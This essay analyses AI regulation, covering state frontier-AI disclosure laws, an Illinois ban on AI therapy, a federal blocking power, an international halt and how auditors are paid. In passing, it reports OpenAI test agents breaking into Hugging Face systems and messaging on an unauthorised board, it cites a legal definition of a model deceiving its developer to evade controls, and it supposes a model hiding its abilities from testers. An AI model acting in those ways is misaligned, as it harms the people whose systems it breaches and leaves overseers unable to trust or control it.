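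Much of the disagreement is about how likely disaster is. Alexander's Astral Codex Ten review of the book puts MIRI's estimate at roughly 95–99%, and says that he and many others who work on AI safety would put it between 5% and 30%. If a worldwide halt removed the danger completely but had a 5% chance of producing a permanent tyranny as bad as extinction, it would clearly be worth it at a 95% risk of extinction but would gain nothing at 5%. Scher and colleagues say that even a 10% risk of extinction justifies a halt. With the same 5% chance of tyranny, that is true only if the halt removes more than half of the extinction risk.

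### Where the American and Chinese governments stand

An agreement like this isn't close. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping set up a regular dialogue on AI in September 2026, which the White House said would meet by November. They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The two governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely, except that Trump's calls AI "super intelligence".

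On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Nine days later, at a summit in Shenzhen, Xi called for more coordination on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that Trump rejected any "globalist" regulation but also called for caution about AI's few negative aspects. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions.

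None of this limits anyone's training runs or lets an inspector into a data centre. Common Dreams reports that Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't believe that now.

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to accept their whole plan at once. They propose starting with openness and confidence-building, of which a channel for reporting incidents is a modest example. Ball thinks Trump is more willing to make a deal with China than Biden was, and may be the least hostile president towards China for some time. The two countries could agree to require similar tests before release long before they were ready to count each other's chips. American companies would then lose less ground by testing carefully, as long as each government could tell that the other was doing the tests.

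## The tests applied to four proposals

Three American states have passed laws that make the biggest AI developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks, although only California's has taken effect. Illinois also forbids AI therapy. A federal power to block frontier models and an international halt are still proposals. The same five tests apply to each of the four measures: whether it lowers the harm, what it costs, who gains, whether anyone can enforce it, and whether a government can undo a mistake. The results differ because the measures do very different things.

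### What California, New York and Illinois require

The three state laws share most of their definitions. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. The leading models now use about ten times that. A "large frontier developer" is a company that trains such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control.

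California's law came first, and GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces its text. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, covering details such as its intended uses, and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model could be dangerous, what they do about the danger, how they protect the weights from theft, and how they manage the risks of using their models internally. They must also send the state a summary of any assessments of those internal risks, normally every three months.

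New York and Illinois copied most of this, as New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* show. The main differences are these:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
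| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Compulsory filing and fee | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

From January 2027, a large developer in New York may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the state's costs, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). Illinois has the same rule. The rule is closer to what Friedman called registration than to a developer licence, since the Illinois act gives officials no grounds for refusing a company. A company that doesn't file pays $1,000 a day.

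The other two states have no equivalent of the Illinois audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the company may restrict copying and note-taking. The company must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days. The auditor checks whether the company has obeyed the law and followed its own framework, but the company still decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

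### Disclosure and audit laws

A company that writes a weak framework and follows it complies with all three laws, so the laws can lower the risk only if somebody acts on what the company discloses. An official might ask questions, an employee might report a false statement, or a court might use the framework as evidence of what the company knew.

The Hugging Face break-in is a useful test of the duty to report "critical safety incidents". The laws recognise four kinds. The break-in doesn't fit the first three, because two require a death or injury and the third requires harm on the scale of a catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but it excludes behaviour that a test was designed to bring out. OpenAI's test was designed to bring out hacking, but the agents also exchanged messages on an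 unauthorised board, so it is debatable whether the fourth kind applies. Legislators should widen the definition, because it may leave out the best-known frontier incident of the year.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework called for, which would violate the California law. OpenAI disputed the group's reading of the framework. This case and thezvi's complaint that Anthropic keeps a separate document for California suggest that companies may write their frameworks vaguely or only to satisfy the law, but two disputed accusations are too little evidence to tell how common that is.

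The California and New York legislatures found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. If so, the laws cost those companies little and also change little, at least until one of them wants to stop publishing them. Even a small reduction in risk would justify the cost. Suppose ten developers each spend $5 million a year on compliance. The laws would be worth that $50 million if they lowered the yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by one in 200,000, or of a $100 billion disaster by one in 2,000. Nobody can measure changes that small, but a protected whistleblower or an early incident report could plausibly make a difference of that size.

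Incumbents gain some convenience. OpenAI has endorsed the shared framework as the basis of a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. In Illinois, auditors will gain customers who are required by law to hire them, and they may later lobby for more audits. Small developers lose little because most of the duties start at $500 million in revenue.

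The legislative history looks more like corrosive capture than like a barrier to entry:

- An early version of California's bill required audits from 2030, to give an auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law requires none.
- A later analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill and two technology trade groups opposed it.
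- New York cut its maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.
- MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that the state also dropped audits and whistleblower protections.

The New York Law Journal (2025) reports that the governor pressed for lower penalties and calls the stakes "modest". A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. This doesn't prove that lobbying caused the changes, since the governor may have wanted New York's law to match California's. But someone who suspects capture here should ask for higher fines and better audits, the opposite of what Sacks wants.

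The attorneys general can enforce the laws against companies with offices and customers in their states. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so few big developers could avoid them. But the clauses on fines in California and Illinois name only large developers, so a smaller company that trained a frontier model and hid an incident would face no fine under them. A mistaken reporting duty is easy to undo, because repealing it leaves behind only some published documents.

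The libertarian objections don't defeat these laws. The better criticism is that the laws are weak. Two findings could change that verdict. If audits showed that frameworks never affected a decision to release a model, the laws would be futile. If the paperwork took many safety researchers away from their work, as in 1a3orn's story about Alice, the laws might backfire.

### A ban on AI therapy

The Illinois therapy law does much worse. It may not cover the general chatbots behind the best-known harms, and it forbids the kind of product that did well in a trial, so its effect on the harm is disputed and it could make the harm worse. If most users of the therapy app Ash turned to a general chatbot with weaker safeguards when Ash left Illinois, the law backfired for them, but if most found a human therapist, it did what its supporters hoped. Nobody seems to have surveyed them, although a survey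 would cost little.

The ban mainly harms people who can't find or afford a therapist, and it benefits therapists. Officials can enforce it against a company that advertises therapy, but would struggle to prove that a conversation with ChatGPT was therapy. The legislature could repeal the act at any time, though that would mean disappointing an organised profession to help unorganised patients.

So the objection that licensing protects insiders holds here, at least against the ban on supervised conversations, but it doesn't rule out all regulation of AI therapy. A rule that let a product onto the market after a successful trial would protect patients and give newcomers a way in. The conclusion about the ban would change if good trials found that supervised therapy chatbots caused serious harm more often than leaving people on a waiting list.

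### A power to block frontier models

Amodei's proposed blocking power targets harm to bystanders, where the libertarian case for leaving people alone is weakest. It would also cover training and internal use, so it could apply to the kind of test that went wrong at OpenAI. How much it would reduce the risk depends mostly on how good the government's tests are, which is unknown.

In the invented figures from the discussion of approval, the moderate test causes delays that cost $99 billion, and each of the ten dangerous models would do $50 billion of harm. The test is therefore worth using if it catches at least two of them. This isn't a demanding standard, but a regulator couldn't easily tell whether its test met it. A model that hides its abilities from the testers leaves no record of it, and an approved model that never causes a disaster may still have been dangerous.

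Established companies would gain some advantage because they can wait longer than newcomers, but how much depends on how long decisions take and how early the regulator states its requirements. The government could enforce a block against American developers but could influence Chinese ones only indirectly, through the supply of chips. If a danger spreads through open-weight models, a successful block would therefore delay it by about half a year.

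A company can release a wrongly blocked model after an appeal, and it can withdraw a wrongly approved one unless it has published the weights. This is a reason to use the power to block releases more readily when a company plans to publish the weights than when it could reverse the release.

A broad power to block any model that officials consider harmful would fail these tests, since it would cost more, attract heavy lobbying and give officials a way to punish companies they dislike. A narrow power with published tests, quick appeals and court review looks better than the secret approvals the government already gives, though this is a judgement, because outsiders don't know how the secret system works. Evidence that the published tests miss nearly all dangerous models would reverse the verdict on the narrow power.

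### An international halt

A halt in one country probably makes things worse if it lasts long enough for less careful developers elsewhere to take the lead. An international halt avoids that problem if nearly every country with advanced chips obeys it, so its success depends mainly on enforcement. No treaty or inspectors exist today, and Trump has rejected global rules that might constrain AI.

People would lose an enormous amount, since they would go without whatever better models could have given them, possibly for decades. It's hard to call the plan regulatory capture, because the leading AI companies would lose their main business and Amodei opposes the idea. Governments would gain power, and libertarians reasonably fear that governments would keep it after the danger had passed. Countries can easily leave a treaty on paper, but the inspectors and the habit of monitoring computers could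 outlast it.

Whether the halt is worth its dangers still depends mostly on the chance of catastrophe. If the chance of a permanent tyranny is still 5%, and we ignore economic costs, someone who puts the risk of extinction at 20% should want the halt only if it would remove more than a quarter of that risk. For someone who puts the risk at 95%, removing about a twentieth of it would be enough.

Governments can't adopt an effective halt now, so the practical question is whether to prepare for one. Some of the preparation is worthwhile even if no halt ever happens, such as agreeing on tests with China and finding out where the advanced chips are, which would also help to enforce export controls. The proposal would benefit more from a working method for telling, from outside a data centre's software, whether the chips are training a new model than from another argument about the odds.

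| | Disclosure and audit | Ban on AI therapy | Blocking power | International halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it lower the harm? | Unknown; plausibly a little | Disputed; it may miss the worst cases | Unknown; depends on the tests | Disputed; only if nearly all countries obey |
| What does it cost? | Probably little, but unmeasured | Known in kind: some patients lose access | Unknown; mostly delay | Very large, size unknown |
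| Who gains? | Auditors, and firms that already comply | Therapists | Firms that can afford to wait | Governments |
| Can anyone enforce it? | Yes, with small fines | Only against products sold as therapy | Yes at home, indirectly abroad | Not today |
| Can a mistake be undone? | Easily | Yes, against organised resistance | Usually, if appeals are quick | Disputed |
| Verdict | Keep and strengthen | Replace with required trials | Worth having if narrow | Prepare, but no national halt |
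| What would change it? | Proof that frameworks are ignored | Trials showing serious harm | Proof that the tests miss nearly everything | Inspection that works |

### Who the rule covers

Although legislators can't keep companies from lobbying, they can write laws that leave less for lobbyists to influence. They usually begin with a threshold that exempts small companies.

A revenue threshold is simple to check, and the state laws count affiliates so that a company can't split itself up to fall below it. But a company may have a dangerous model long before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without a product on the market. It could train a frontier model and still not count as a large developer.

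A computing threshold applies to the model instead. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) explains how it can cover too many models or too few. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more ordinary models. It can also miss small models that are surprisingly capable. OpenAI's o1-mini beat many larger models at mathematics and coding in 2024, yet it almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. Models like it gain much of their ability from the computing used for each answer, which a threshold based on training doesn't count.

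Companies can also argue about which computing counts towards the threshold. If one model writes training data for another, they might dispute whether the first model's computing counts towards the second's total, or whether a failed run counts twice when engineers restart it from halfway. The state laws settle part of this by including fine-tuning and other later training, but they don't mention training data produced by another model. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to choose whichever interpretation keeps them just below the threshold, and regulators to spend scarce time checking.

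They would rather regulate the firm. A law could apply to any company that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research and cover everything risky the company does, including how it guards its research secrets and watches for sabotage by insiders. In 2025 they estimated that five to ten American developers were at the frontier. A rule like this would have applied to OpenAI during the Hugging Face test, regardless of the model's size or whether OpenAI meant to release it. It would also cover a company like Safe Superintelligence.

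Its weak point is the developer who builds something dangerous cheaply or modifies someone else's open-weight model. Accountants might also classify AI research as something else. And a regulator that deals with the same seven companies every week may come to see the world as they do, which is what Kwak described as cultural capture.

### Laws that expire

A rule with an expiry date lapses unless legislators renew it. California's SB 53 instead requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes, but an outdated threshold stays in force until the legislature acts.

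Congress has renewed some laws with expiry dates and let others lapse. It created a federal backstop for terrorism insurance in 2002 as a three-year programme, and had renewed it four times by 2019 with the support of the insurance and property industries. But it let the 1994 ban on certain semi-automatic rifles lapse in 2004. Expiry dates seem to favour rules with an organised constituency. A serious drawback is that a captured rule might therefore survive its expiry date more easily than a rule that protects a scattered public. Requiring an independent evaluation before the vote would help a little, because the public's side would at least have some evidence.

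### How to pay the people who check

Under the Illinois act, the developer will choose and pay its auditor. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee can't depend on its findings, but it will still want next year's contract. Wei and colleagues recommend independent sources of funding for work on AI. From January 2027, Illinois will charge large developers a share of the cost of running the act. Without much trouble, it could add the auditors' fees to that charge and assign the auditors itself. Companies would then lobby the agency over the assignments, but at least they would have to do it collectively.

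Independent pay doesn't make an auditor diligent, though. In 2019 Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and now at Anthropic, and the law professor Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets" partly to address that problem. The government would set safety targets and license private regulators, and every AI company would have to hire one. The regulators would compete to find better ways of checking companies, and would do so much faster than an agency could write rules. But they might instead compete to be lenient, as the credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis.

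Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, built a mathematical model of how the government should pay such regulators. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good detection tools. With them, it catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, and without them it never does. The AI companies see whether the regulator has invested, then decide whether to take safety precautions. Skipping precautions is faster and may win the race to market, but risks a disaster. In the interesting cases, companies behave well only if they face a regulator with good tools.

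The tools cost the regulator 1 unit, and the government's payment is 1.2 units. The regulator's profit then depends on what the payment is for:

| The government pays | Profit with good tools | Profit without them |
|---|---|---|
| A flat fee to everyone | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Only for catching an unsafe company | −1 | 0 |
| Always, unless the regulator misses an unsafe company | 0.2 | 0 |

If a regulator is paid only for catches, good tools can leave it with no income, because they deter companies from cutting corners and there is nobody to catch. The regulator then stops investing, and the companies go back to cutting corners. The third arrangement pays the regulator for deterring them. Bova and colleagues simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that tended to copy their most successful peers. When regulators were paid only for catches, none invested in the long run. When the government took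 the payment back after a miss, many regulators invested, though not all, and companies became safer.

In the model, the arrangement also slowed companies somewhat when the risk was too low to justify it. When the risk was uncertain, it still struck a better balance than direct government regulation. But frontier AI has a handful of developers who plan ahead, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that such companies may not learn by copying their peers.

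The model also assumes that the government always finds out about a miss. If it finds out only with probability q, a regulator without good tools expects to keep 1.2 × (1 − q) units. Buying good tools is then worthwhile only if the fee is more than 1/q units, so a government that discovers half of all misses would have to pay more than 2 units instead of just over 1. With a danger like an engineered epidemic, the government might not discover a miss until the epidemic has started. Even with private regulators, then, a competent public regulator is still needed to do its own spot checks.

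The Illinois audit matches the first row of the table, a flat fee, which gives an auditor no financial reason to look hard. The state could improve the audit by making auditors return the fee if officials later proved they had missed a serious violation.

### Trading certification for protection from lawsuits

Clark and Hadfield would require every AI company to hire a regulator, while Ball would make it voluntary. Under Ball's proposal, the government would authorise several private bodies, and a developer that met one body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over what customers did with its models. Companies that found the standards too burdensome could stay out and accept the risk of lawsuits, so an incumbent couldn't use the standards to shut out a newcomer. The private bodies could also pass safety information between competitors, who might otherwise face antitrust claims for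 sharing it.

The protection covers only misuse by customers, so a company whose own agents broke into somebody's computers during a test could still be sued. But a person injured by a customer's misuse could no longer recover money from the developer, and the criminal responsible probably couldn't pay. The scheme gets better precautions partly by limiting victims' right to compensation, which many libertarians ought to dislike, since they usually prefer courts to regulators.

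The bargain is also weakest for the largest harms. In the earlier example, a firm worth $100 billion faced an expected loss of at most $1 billion from a 1% chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. Even if all the damage came from misuse, protection from lawsuits over it would be worth at most $1 billion to the firm. The firm wouldn't accept a standard that required the $5 billion precaution unless certification also saved it at least $4 billion elsewhere. So Ball's bargain could work well for fraud and ordinary cyberattacks, but a government that fears a catastrophe would also need a compulsory rule.

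California's SB 813, a bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney, adopted a version of this idea. As introduced in 2025, it would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and given certified developers a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Fathom, the non-profit where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his proposal, backed the bill. The bill's value to the public would depend heavily on the attorney general's willingness to drop lenient certifiers, because a company that could get the same legal protection from a lax certifier would have little reason to pay for a strict one. Legislators could reduce this problem by making the defence rebuttable, so that an injured person could still win by showing that the developer had been careless.

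The 2025 version of AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out certain audits, and would have let the public report auditors' misconduct. The best payment scheme in *Both Eyes Open* depends on discovering what auditors miss, and a public record of this kind would make that easier. Enrolment alone is another case of registration and keeps out almost nobody. It would become a barrier to entry if a later legislature added an exam and a long apprenticeship and let established auditors decide who had passed.
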